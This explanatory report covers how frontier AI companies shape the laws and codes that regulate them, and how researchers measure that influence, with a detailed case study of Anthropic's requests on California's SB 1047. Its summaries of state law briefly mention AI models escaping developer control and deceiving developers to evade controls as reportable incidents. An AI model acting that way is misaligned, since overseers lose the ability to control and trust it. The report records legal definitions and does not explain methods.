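# How frontier AI developers influence the laws and codes that bind them

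## How can a company take part in writing the rules it must follow?

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write software, answer expert questions and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The best-known American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2024, lawmakers in California, New York, Illinois, Brussels and Washington have written or tried to write rules for these firms, and the firms have tried to shape those rules.

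California's AI law defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025), a guide by the law firm Latham & Watkins. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, which, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same two thresholds, which very few firms meet. *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, puts only a handful of models above the computing threshold in July 2026, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The EU's AI Act sets the computing threshold for its most demanding model duties ten times lower, at 10^25.

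The lawmakers are worried about catastrophic risk, which California law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

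The main tool against catastrophic risk from AI models is the safety framework, a developer's written plan for assessing and limiting that risk. A typical framework describes the capabilities that would make a model dangerous, the precautions each capability requires, and how the company protects its model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy). Anthropic published such a plan in 2023, before any law required one. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, called it a safety and security protocol, and the state's later law, SB 53, calls it a frontier AI framework.

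A law built around safety frameworks lets a company write some of its own rules, even if the company never speaks to a legislator. The state can require the developer to write a framework that covers certain topics, publish it and follow it, but the developer sets the danger thresholds. The arguments over these laws are largely about how much the state should add to the rules developers write for themselves.

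Lawmakers also depend on the companies for facts. The best evidence about a model's hazards comes from tests before release, from how staff use the model internally, and from near-misses that outsiders may never hear about. Independent researchers can test a released model, but they need the developer's permission to study it before then. The US government has little more access than they do, because the federal reviews of new frontier models that President Trump set up in mid-2026 are voluntary, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes.

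The new state laws require developers to give governments some information. Under SB 53, large developers must send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. They must also report every critical safety incident. In the Illinois version, according to Crowell & Moring, these incidents are unauthorised access to model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to evade its controls in a way that raises catastrophic risk. California's legislators were not receiving any of this information when they were writing their bills. A legislator who wanted to know whether a company could confirm an incident within 72 hours had to ask people whose employer would pay the fine for missing the deadline. Academics and former employees could help, but their knowledge was older or more limited.

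This dependence leads people to allege regulatory capture, in which a regulator or lawmaker comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. The allegation is hard to prove, partly because companies influence the text of rules in such different ways.

### From facts to finished bills

The least direct way for a company to take part is to supply information to the people drafting the rules. The EU built this into the drafting of its Code of Practice, the voluntary document that describes how providers of general-purpose AI models can meet their duties under the AI Act. Independent experts chaired the work, and nearly 1,000 participants could comment. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, model providers were also invited to separate workshops with the chairs, which fed into each round of drafting, because providers are the Code's "main addressees".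 A provider in such a workshop can influence the Code without proposing any wording. For example, if it persuades the chairs that a test is impractical, they may remove it.

Arguing a position brings a company a little closer to writing the rules. OpenAI endorsed Illinois's SB 315, the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, and called it "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws in the country". On the day the Illinois House passed the bill unanimously, OpenAI also released its own governance framework, designed to fit the California, New York and Illinois requirements. A company that endorses a bill signals to legislators that it won't fight them for supporting it, but they still decide the wording.

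A company can also list the changes it wants, usually in a support-if-amended letter, which formally promises a legislature that the company will support a bill if those changes are made. Anthropic sent one about SB 1047 in July 2024. Among other things, it wanted the bill to narrow pre-harm enforcement, which is the power to penalise or stop a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has happened. Such letters put dated requests on the record, so political scientists studying influence can compare what a group asked for with what the final text contains, a measure they call preference attainment.

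A company takes a more direct part when it supplies wording. *TIME* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had proposed amendments to the EU's draft AI Act in 2022, and that several of the changes appeared in the text the European Parliament approved. A ready-made clause saves work for a busy legislative office. It also settles small choices that a general request leaves open, such as whether to write "material" or "reasonable", "may" or "shall".

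The most direct way for a company to take part is to draft the whole bill. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety law that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the draft set out proposals "which we have been advocating for with federal and state lawmakers since June".

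The draft included preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower ones from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject. Safety advocates attacked it, and Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough" and would change, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*. A private company was revising statutory language in response to public criticism, which is ordinarily a committee's job. But only a member of Congress can introduce a bill, so a company with a finished draft still needs a sponsor.

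How directly a company takes part in drafting a rule is therefore a poor guide to its influence. A fact it presents in a workshop may permanently change a rule if the drafting group's chairs accept it, while a complete bill it writes can circulate for months and never become law.

Companies can also try to influence a law without helping to draft it, for example by speaking as an industry through trade associations. When two members of Congress released a draft AI law in June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* listed industry groups among the draft's opponents, alongside civil society and labor. Such opposition is hard to trace to any one member company.

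Companies and their executives can use campaign money to influence the legislators who vote on the rules. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its early backing came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave as an individual. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York assembly member who sponsored the state's frontier AI bill and was then running for Congress. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports AI safeguards.

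Companies can also threaten to leave a market or to not sign a code. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. Leaving a market of 450 million people would be expensive. Refusing to sign a voluntary code costs far less, and Meta refused to sign the EU's in July 2025.

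### When a text can still change

A company can do little through any of these routes once the text is final, which happens later than news coverage of a vote might suggest.

In Congress, a company can seek changes to a bill before it is formally introduced. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published their 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. Obernolte said they wanted "to hear from stakeholders, experts, and the public" before introducing it. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed seven weeks later. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure drawn from the broader draft. During those seven weeks, anyone who wanted to change the frontier provisions could try to do so without needing a committee vote.

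Once a bill exists, committees can amend it, and a committee chair can make amendments a condition of letting it through. In California, this happens especially quickly to costly bills. Each chamber's appropriations committee holds them on a "suspense file" and then decides on hundreds in one hearing, announcing amendments with little or no debate. The Assembly's committee passed SB 1047 with substantial changes in August 2024, some weeks after Anthropic had written to the committee's chair.

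Once a bill passes both chambers, California's governor can sign or veto it but, if it is a policy bill, cannot edit it. In September, developers therefore have one person to persuade instead of 120 legislators. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. A veto also shapes the next attempt, because its sponsor can work from the governor's written objections. SB 53 came from the same senator a year later, and Latham & Watkins call it a "streamlined successor".

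New York's governor has more room to change a bill, because she can agree to sign it on the condition that the legislature later amends it. This is called a chapter amendment. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December with a memo that set out her concerns and the agreement to amend, and she signed the amended law on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, another law firm's analysis, says the second text "substantially" overhauled the first. Much of the bargaining over RAISE thus took place after the public votes, when lobbying is hardest for outsiders to follow.

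The EU's Code went through successive drafts rather than a legislature, and each draft reopened the text. The process began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024, and four working groups then met after each draft. Participants could speak in the meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The second draft appeared on 19 December 2024 and the third on 11 March 2025. The European Commission had planned to finish from May onward, but the final Code came out in July. Repeated two-week deadlines are routine for a large company with a policy staff but a burden for a charity with one specialist, even though both have an equal right to comment.

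The rules can also change after a law is adopted. New York's financial regulator, which will run RAISE, can make rules under it and can consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". California gave its agency no comparable power, but SB 53 requires a yearly review of whether its definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer still fit the technology. Changing those definitions would affect which companies the law covers.

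New York and California also included equivalence clauses, which let a developer satisfy the state's incident-reporting duty by following a federal standard that the state has designated as substantially equivalent or stricter. A future federal rule could therefore change how a developer meets its duty in either state, and the same firms will be in Washington to lobby on that rule. Federal preemption would go further and override the state duty altogether. The June 2026 draft proposed a three-year bar on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models.

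### The texts and where they stand

OpenAI backed Illinois's AI safety law, whose audit rule goes further than the better-known laws in California and New York. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives the law's staggered dates. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would place heavier duties on larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again.

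| Text | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | A safety and security protocol, and steps to prevent critical harms, including downstream misuse | Dead: Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 |
| EU Code of Practice | For signatories, measures on transparency, copyright and, for the riskiest models, safety and security | Final since July 2025; signing is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it have applied since August 2025 |
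| SB 53, California | A published safety framework, transparency reports, and incident reports within 15 days | Law since 29 September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 |
| RAISE Act, New York | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement to the regulator | Amended law signed 27 March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| SB 315, Illinois | Much the same as SB 53, with incident reports within 72 hours and a yearly independent audit | Signed 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
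| FRONTIER Act, US House | Risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports under one national standard | Introduced 23 July 2026; not law |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | Checks by registered outside evaluators; a court order before the government can block a model | A company draft, public since 16 October 2026; Anthropic has promised to revise its preemption clause |

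## How can anyone tell whether a company's request changed the text?

Suppose a developer asks a legislature for a longer reporting deadline, and the next version of the bill has one. The request may have caused the change, but the sponsor may already have decided on it, a university may have asked for the same thing, or an aide may have told the developer what was coming before it wrote its letter. The company influenced the text only if the text would have come out differently without it. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the company, so they have to infer its influence from evidence of what did happen.

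### Counting granted requests

The simplest method, preference attainment, compares a company's requests with the final text. It works well with a support-if-amended letter, which already lists the requests. *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU* (Dür, 2008) describes using the method on the EU's position in the Doha round of world trade talks. Dür split the position into 19 aspects and counted how many matched the demands of business groups. A big advantage of the method is that it includes concessions won in private, since they still appear in the final text.

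Suppose a developer sends a legislature ten requests about an AI safety bill, and the finished law contains six of them. Suppose also that a university, a civil liberties group and the state's attorney general each asked for a different one of those six. Only the developer sought the other three, which make up 30 per cent of its list. But its support may have been decisive on the shared requests, and the bill's sponsor may have been planning the other three changes anyway. From the count alone, we can conclude only that the developer's requests changed the law in between none and six of the ten cases, or at most 60 per cent.

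The developer also controls the list of requests, so its score can change even when what it wants and the law it gets stay the same. If it adds five demands that it doesn't care about, so that it has something to give up later, and the legislature refuses them all, the score falls from 60 per cent to 40 per cent (six out of fifteen). If it instead guesses which four of its original ten requests will fail and leaves them out of the letter, it scores 100 per cent (six out of six). Dür notes more generally that researchers usually learn the position a group took, which may be strategic, and have to guess what the group actually wanted.

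Counting also treats every request as equally important. Dür points out that a group could win on only 20 per cent of its issues and still be quite influential if those were the ones it cared about. A high score can also overstate influence. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center study of comments on economically important US regulations, found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify the language succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests succeeded significantly less often. A company that asked for seven clarifications and three cuts in its liability could score 70 per cent without getting any of the cuts it cared about.

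Whether a company succeeded also depends on how the law compares with what it would have faced if no law had passed. *Measuring Lobbying Success Spatially* (2014) showed that estimates of success differ depending on whether researchers take this fallback into account. Suppose that on a scale of strictness, no law is 0, the developer's preference is 2, the original bill is 9 and the final law is 6. The final law is three points closer to the developer's preference than the bill was, but it is still four points away, and no law would have been only two points away. Whether the amendment was a victory therefore depends on whether the bill could have been stopped.

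Companies can influence a text without requesting anything. The European Commission probably anticipates how farm lobbies will react before it proposes any reform of farm policy, so the lobbies have less to ask for. Similarly, if a bill's sponsor leaves liability out of the first draft to avoid a fight, developers benefit, but comparing their letters with the amendments won't show this influence.

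All of this applies to Anthropic's 2024 requests on SB 1047, which are easy to score and just as easy to over-read.

### Comparing the wording

Comparing the wording of a submission with that of a law gives more specific evidence, because two people seldom write the same forty words independently. For the 2019 series *Copy, Paste, Legislate*, USA Today, The Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity used software to compare nearly a million American state bills with model bills that companies, industry groups and advocacy organisations had written. They found at least 10,000 bills from an eight-year period that copied a model almost entirely, and more than 2,100 of those became law.

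Copied words are good evidence of where a text came from, but weaker evidence that the law would have had a different effect without them, since a legislator who already wanted the policy may have copied them just to save drafting. The political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found in 2014 that state lawmakers with less time and staff relied more on model bills from the American Legislative Exchange Council, a network of businesses and conservative legislators. This suggests that the council's help with drafting mattered as well as its arguments.

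Frontier AI laws share much of their content, so a letter to New York lawmakers that quotes the California statute will match the New York law even if nobody read the letter. Ideas also pass in both directions between the laws and the companies' own safety frameworks. Text matching also misses deletions that follow from a conversation. For example, if an engineer persuades an aide that a test is impossible, the aide may strike the clause and leave no text to match.

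### Following the paper trail

Researchers who use process tracing try to reconstruct the steps between the request and the result. They use documents, press reports and interviews to find out what the company wanted, whom it met, how those people responded and what they then changed. Dür's example is Maria Green Cowles's 1995 study of the Single European Act, which relaunched European integration in the 1980s. Cowles argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a group of large companies, had helped to get the Act passed. Her evidence was the group's access to the decision-makers, the appearance of its ideas in their decisions, and the timing.

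Done well, this method is the only one of the three that can rule out rival explanations one at a time. But it needs an unbroken chain of evidence, and lobbying is often private, so a researcher who finds no record of a meeting may wrongly conclude that nobody met. Interviews can fill gaps in the record, but lobbyists have reasons to exaggerate their impact, officials like to insist that they made up their own minds, and both misremember.

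Researchers can also disagree about how much influence a complete chain of evidence shows. An oil companies' forum blocked a proposed EU compensation fund for oil pollution and got decisions moved to the international level. The researcher who studied the case nevertheless concluded that the forum wasn't particularly influential, because it had affected only technical questions. Dür disagrees, and for AI laws his objection seems right, because a technical definition can decide which companies a law covers.

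A vivid document can mislead researchers as badly as a missing one. In an 1892 letter, the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the railroads' federal regulator. He predicted that the commission would come to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as evidence that the railroads captured their regulator. Carpenter and Moss argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that it shows only what one interested observer expected.

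A regulator may acknowledge a company's comment without changing the rule in response. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. In roughly two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a public comment, it made no accompanying change to the binding text. Love's explanation is that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court.

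Some researchers ask participants or experts who was influential instead of tracing a request through to the text. This is easy and covers every channel of influence at once, but it measures only reputation for influence. On European trade policy, for example, campaign groups and business lobbyists each complain about the other's power.

Dür concludes that counting requests tends to overestimate influence and tracing tends to underestimate it, and he recommends combining methods. That seems the best available approach, although he concedes there is no rule for what to do when the methods disagree.

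### Why lawmakers might agree without a bribe

Evidence about a single clause is usually incomplete, so it matters whether the lawmaker had a plausible reason to accept the company's request. Several theories describe such reasons without assuming corruption.

In the best-known account of regulatory capture, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), George Stigler argued that industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Each firm has a lot at stake and can organise easily, while the public's losses are spread thinly over millions of people. In the classic version, established firms want strict rules to keep newcomers out. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) applies the idea to AI, warning that lawmakers who hurry to regulate may expose the public to capture by the dominant companies they consult.

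Stigler also thought that one could infer a law's true purpose from who gained by it. Carpenter and Moss attack this reasoning at length. Almost any regulation makes somebody better off, so a search for winners will find some whether or not they had anything to do with the law. A rule that only large developers can afford to follow fits Stigler's theory, but it fits equally well with a legislature that wanted to regulate large developers.

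*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) tries to explain why lobbyists spend most of their time with legislators who already agree with them. If lobbyists were buying votes or changing minds, they should concentrate on undecided legislators. The sums involved are also surprisingly small. One study the paper discusses estimated that farm groups won votes on the 1985 farm bill by raising their contributions by only $180. Hall and Deardorff argue that a legislator has more causes than time or staff to pursue them, and that a lobbyist who supplies research, political intelligence and drafting makes it easier to work on one of them. The legislator's opinions stay the same, but a larger share of their effort goes to the lobbyist's cause.

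If that is right, asking whether a developer changed a senator's mind will often miss the influence. The senator may have wanted a transparency law all along, and the developer's help may explain why the office finished that bill and dropped another. The theory also explains why advocacy groups with no campaign money to offer still get access, so a developer's help to one office competes with theirs.

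Wagner (2010) argues in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* that US agencies can end up hearing mostly from well-funded participants. Agencies must consider every comment they receive on a proposed rule, and nothing limits how much anyone sends, so these participants can submit so much technical detail that poorer groups can't keep up and drop out. Wagner calls this information capture and argues that it can happen even if officials resist and nobody intends it. Her theory fits a legislature only loosely, because legislators don't have to consider every letter they receive. It fits the EU's Code of Practice better, which had successive drafts and two-week deadlines, and it would fit any future rulemaking under New York's RAISE Act.

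To look for signs of information capture in AI policy, Tran and colleagues gathered 2,664 substantive comments on 40 US federal dockets and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. At equal length, comments from universities, civil society, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. University comments cited research articles at about eight times the business rate. This is some evidence against the idea that companies swamp agencies with studies, at least through public comments. But citations measure technical burden imperfectly, since a company can fill pages with uncited engineering claims, and the study didn't cover private meetings.

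In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book, the legal scholar James Kwak adds a social explanation of why regulators went along with the deregulation of finance before 2008. As ProMarket summarises his argument, regulators more readily adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they see as having higher status, and people they know socially. They may sincerely come to believe that what the industry wants is good for the public. This theory is the hardest to test on a text, because regulators who share a company's assumptions can write them into the text without the company sending a request.

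### What the studies of influence have found

*A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) provides the clearest evidence that business has an advantage in rulemaking. Yackee and Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 federal rules between 1994 and 2001, and found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on the content of final rules. This influence increased with the business share of the comments on a rule.

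Other studies have found weaker effects. A large American project that Dür summarises followed 98 issues and asked the lobbyists on each about their positions and resources. Money predicted success only weakly, and business groups did only slightly better than others. Tran and colleagues also cite computational studies of large numbers of comments that found, at best, weak associations between requests and final rules. The results may differ partly because the studies covered different kinds of issues. A big public fight tends to have well-organised groups on both sides, while a routine rule may attract hardly anyone except the firms it affects. Frontier AI bills have been fought over publicly for their main provisions, but their definitions and deadlines have received much less outside attention, so neither set of results fully applies to them.

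Research on AI policy is mostly about how companies try to influence it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) held 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society in January and February 2024.

| Channel of industry influence | Interviews in which experts called it important (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
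| Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academic research | 10 |
| Managing what information officials see | 9 |
| Status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence companies had. They mainly feared weak rules or none at all, the opposite of Stigler's concern. Only three discussed companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and one of those said barriers to entry were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars.

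These are informed opinions about influence, with the weaknesses that Dür describes. The interviewers showed each expert a table of mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, so the counts partly reflect what was in the table. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. The interviews took place before any American state had passed a frontier AI law, so they are more useful for deciding where to look than for establishing what happened.

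*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) instead draws on news articles about large global AI events. It identifies 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, which compares the companies' techniques with those of the tobacco, drug and oil industries. News reports are a reasonable source for a catalogue of techniques, but they can only include what journalists noticed, and finding a technique in use doesn't establish that it altered a law.

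### When influence becomes capture

A company can improve a law, for example by pointing out that a definition covers the wrong models, so showing that a company changed a law is not enough to show capture. Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for capture, under which regulation must be "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the industry's interest, through the industry's own intent and action. Anyone who alleges capture should offer an account of the public interest that argument or evidence could overturn, and show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry sought the move and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

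They also separate strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new regime, from weak capture, where industry influence has reduced the benefits of a rule that is still worth having. The difference matters for AI laws because people who allege capture often conclude that the law should be repealed. An incident-reporting duty that a developer's lobbying has weakened may still be better than none.

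The New Rambler's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of the book, calls this definition exceptionally demanding and notes that even the editors' best candidate, the US airline regulator of the early 1970s, doesn't clearly meet it. Carpenter and Moss accept that their definition may miss some real cases, but argue that false accusations are currently the bigger problem. The public-interest requirement is especially hard to apply to AI. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for regulation, including preventing harm, fairness, innovation and legal certainty. An amendment that exempts small developers moves the law towards some of these goals and away from others. Researchers can often establish that a company influenced a clause, but not whether that influence amounts to capture.

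### Four tests for a single change

The tests for influence on one clause are more modest, and public records can often answer at least some of them.

Dated versions of a bill usually show whether the request came before the change. If the new wording is older than the company's letter, the letter didn't cause it, although an earlier private conversation might have.

If a sponsor's allies and a developer asked for the same amendment, its adoption alone is weak evidence that the developer changed the text. The evidence is strongest when everyone else who commented opposed the amendment.

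A committee analysis, a draft with the company's edits or a sponsor's explanation can link a company's request to a change in the text. Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. A senator who admits giving way to a company is more believable than a company that boasts of persuading the senator.

**Would the text have passed without the company's request?** This is the hardest question to answer because it concerns something that didn't happen. It helps to know whether the sponsor had defended the old wording, whether the governor had independently objected to it, and whether similar bills elsewhere changed the same way without the company's involvement.

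In the invented example, six of the developer's ten requests succeeded. Three of the six had other backers, so the developer may have helped with those, but nobody can tell how much. Only the developer wanted the other three. Suppose one of them was already in a draft from the week before its letter. Another appeared after the letter, and no one involved has explained why. For the third, the committee credits the developer in its analysis, and the sponsor had defended the old wording until the letter arrived. The developer then has one documented success and one plausible one out of ten requests, rather than six.

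## What did developers change in California's SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in early 2024, and the state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May. A June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) describes the bill as it stood a few weeks before Anthropic requested changes. The bill then applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million. The computing threshold was roughly ten times what any existing model had used, so the bill covered no model then on the market.

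Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety and security protocol that gave "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a biological weapon that caused mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the protocols, accredit auditors and, from 2027, adjust the computing threshold. Developers would have to certify their compliance every year, and from 2028 they would need an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

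The attorney general could sue a developer that broke these rules. The penalty could reach 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. The state could seek these penalties without showing that anyone had been hurt. The bill also made cloud companies check whether large customers were training covered models, required developers and cloud companies to publish uniform prices, and protected employees who reported violations.

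### The changes before Anthropic's letter

By then, legislators had already amended the bill for open-source developers, who publish model weights so that others can download and modify them. These developers objected to a requirement that they be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of a model, because they cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. The Assembly committee limited the requirement to models and modified versions that the developer controls. It also reserved a seat for the open-source community on a new five-member board that would supervise the Division.

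Another early objection from businesses helped to make the bill stricter. In March 2024 a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce, CalChamber (2024), opposed the requirement that developers determine a model's safety before training it. The bill then let a developer avoid most duties by certifying in advance that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The chamber called this exemption a catch-22, since a company can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and responded by abolishing it, which left every developer of a covered model with the full set of duties. It also made audits compulsory in the same round of amendments.

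### What Anthropic asked for

On 23 July 2024 Hank Dempsey, who handled state policy for Anthropic, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied in Wiener. In this support-if-amended letter, Anthropic (2024) made six main requests and nine minor ones. It promised to support the bill if the legislature granted all of them, but said it "may or may not" do so if the legislature granted only some.

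Most of Anthropic's main requests came from the idea that the state should hold a developer liable if a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, rather than judge in advance whether the developer's precautions were good enough. Developers would still have to publish a protocol, and the state could act against them for misrepresenting it.

Anthropic based its argument partly on its own experience. It had published the industry's first safety framework less than a year earlier, after months of drafting, and had found many ambiguities when it applied the framework to its first product launch. It argued that a new state office with no experience of building frontier models might well require the wrong precautions and be slow to correct them, while companies that faced liability would have a reason to find out what worked.

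The weakness of this argument is that liability deters only companies that take the risk seriously and expect to be able to pay. Anthropic presented the first limit as an advantage, because sceptics of catastrophic risk could decline to guard against it "at their own peril". But a biological weapon would mostly harm other people. The committee's June analysis had quoted a warning from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that waiting for concrete harms would "almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

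Anthropic wanted a stricter rule on misuse than the trade groups did. It thought a developer should share liability for a catastrophe even if somebody else had misused its model. Courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses the laptop to plan an attack, but Anthropic reasoned that a developer can train an AI model to refuse to help.

### The requests against the final text

The Assembly passed the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), on 28 August, and the Senate passed it the next day. The table compares this text with Anthropic's requests. Anthropic's first request takes up two rows because its two halves had different outcomes, which brings the total to sixteen. The first seven rows cover the main requests.

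| Anthropic's request, July 2024 | The bill as passed, August 2024 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the protocol's content to the company | "Reasonable care" replaced "reasonable assurance", but every protocol still had to do nine listed things | Partly adopted |
| Before any harm, enforce only the duties to write, publish and follow a protocol and to be honest about it, and act on imminent catastrophic risks | Main civil penalty only after harm or an imminent threat; court orders possible for any violation | Partly adopted |
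| After a catastrophe, count the protocol's quality in judging whether the developer took reasonable care | Quality listed as a relevant factor | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Division gone, but an existing agency and an enlarged board took over its main powers | Partly adopted |
| Drop uniform pricing | Dropped | Adopted |
| Drop customer checks by cloud providers | Kept | Refused |
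| Protect whistleblowers only over false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protection for reporting any breach of the safety duties, or any model that posed an unreasonable risk | Refused |
| Demand less precise and reproducible test procedures | Test details due before release instead of before training, but still full enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Partly adopted |
| Make clear that outsiders may test a model before the developer has finished testing it | Use for "reasonable evaluation" did not trigger the pre-release duties | Adopted |
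| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Removed | Adopted |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all clause | Catch-all kept; no such exclusion in the definition | Refused |
| Publish a redacted protocol and keep a copy, instead of filing documents with the state | Publication required, plus a copy for the attorney general, who could demand the full version | Partly adopted |
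| Remove whistleblower duties that reach contractors | Duties kept, but contractors could use the developer's reporting channel | Partly adopted |
| Treat a fine-tuned model as new only above $10 million or 10 per cent of the original's cost, whichever is greater | $10 million floor, without the 10 per cent alternative | Partly adopted |
| Replace deletion of model weights, as a remedy, with secure storage | Deletion no longer named, but courts could order any relief they thought appropriate | Partly adopted |
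| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report a safety incident | 72 hours kept | Refused |

The most important change limited enforcement before harm occurred. Under the final text, the attorney general could collect the main civil penalty only for a violation that had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. Another change based the penalty on the cost of computing power alone. For a model just above the $100 million threshold, the maximum was about $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

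Legislators limited enforcement before harm more than Anthropic had asked. Anthropic had been willing to let the state act before any harm occurred if a company never published a safety protocol or lied about one. The final bill would have allowed the main penalty for either offence only if it came with harm or an imminent threat.

The attorney general could still ask a court for an order against any violation. According to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, California courts grant such orders only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of three advocacy groups that formally sponsored the bill, so he had a reason to present the amendments as balanced. His overview is still useful because it also lists changes that developers hadn't requested.

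Abolishing the Frontier Model Division was a limited concession, because its main jobs went to the Government Operations Agency, the department that would have housed it. By Calvin's account, the three most important were adjusting the computing threshold, issuing safety guidance and overseeing auditors. Anthropic had wanted the agency to be able only to raise the threshold, so that the law would cover fewer models over time. The final text let the agency raise or lower it, although only the legislature could change the $100 million floor. The state's rules for auditors, which had been guidance, became binding, and yearly audits would start in 2026.

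Anthropic's fine-tuning request would have changed who was responsible for some modified models. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, and anyone who spent enough on it would become the developer of a new covered model. Anthropic's spending threshold matched the bill's $10 million for an original model that cost $100 million, but it would have risen to $100 million for a billion-dollar original. The original developer would then have stayed responsible for many more modified versions. Anthropic said it wanted to confine the bill's duties to larger, richer companies.

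### Was it "halfway"?

On 21 August, after the Appropriations Committee had passed the amended bill, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the new text was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" (Anthropic 2024). The table supports this. The legislature adopted four of Anthropic's sixteen requests, partly adopted eight and refused four. If each partial adoption counts as half, Anthropic got 50 per cent of what it asked for, both overall and within the main and minor requests taken separately.

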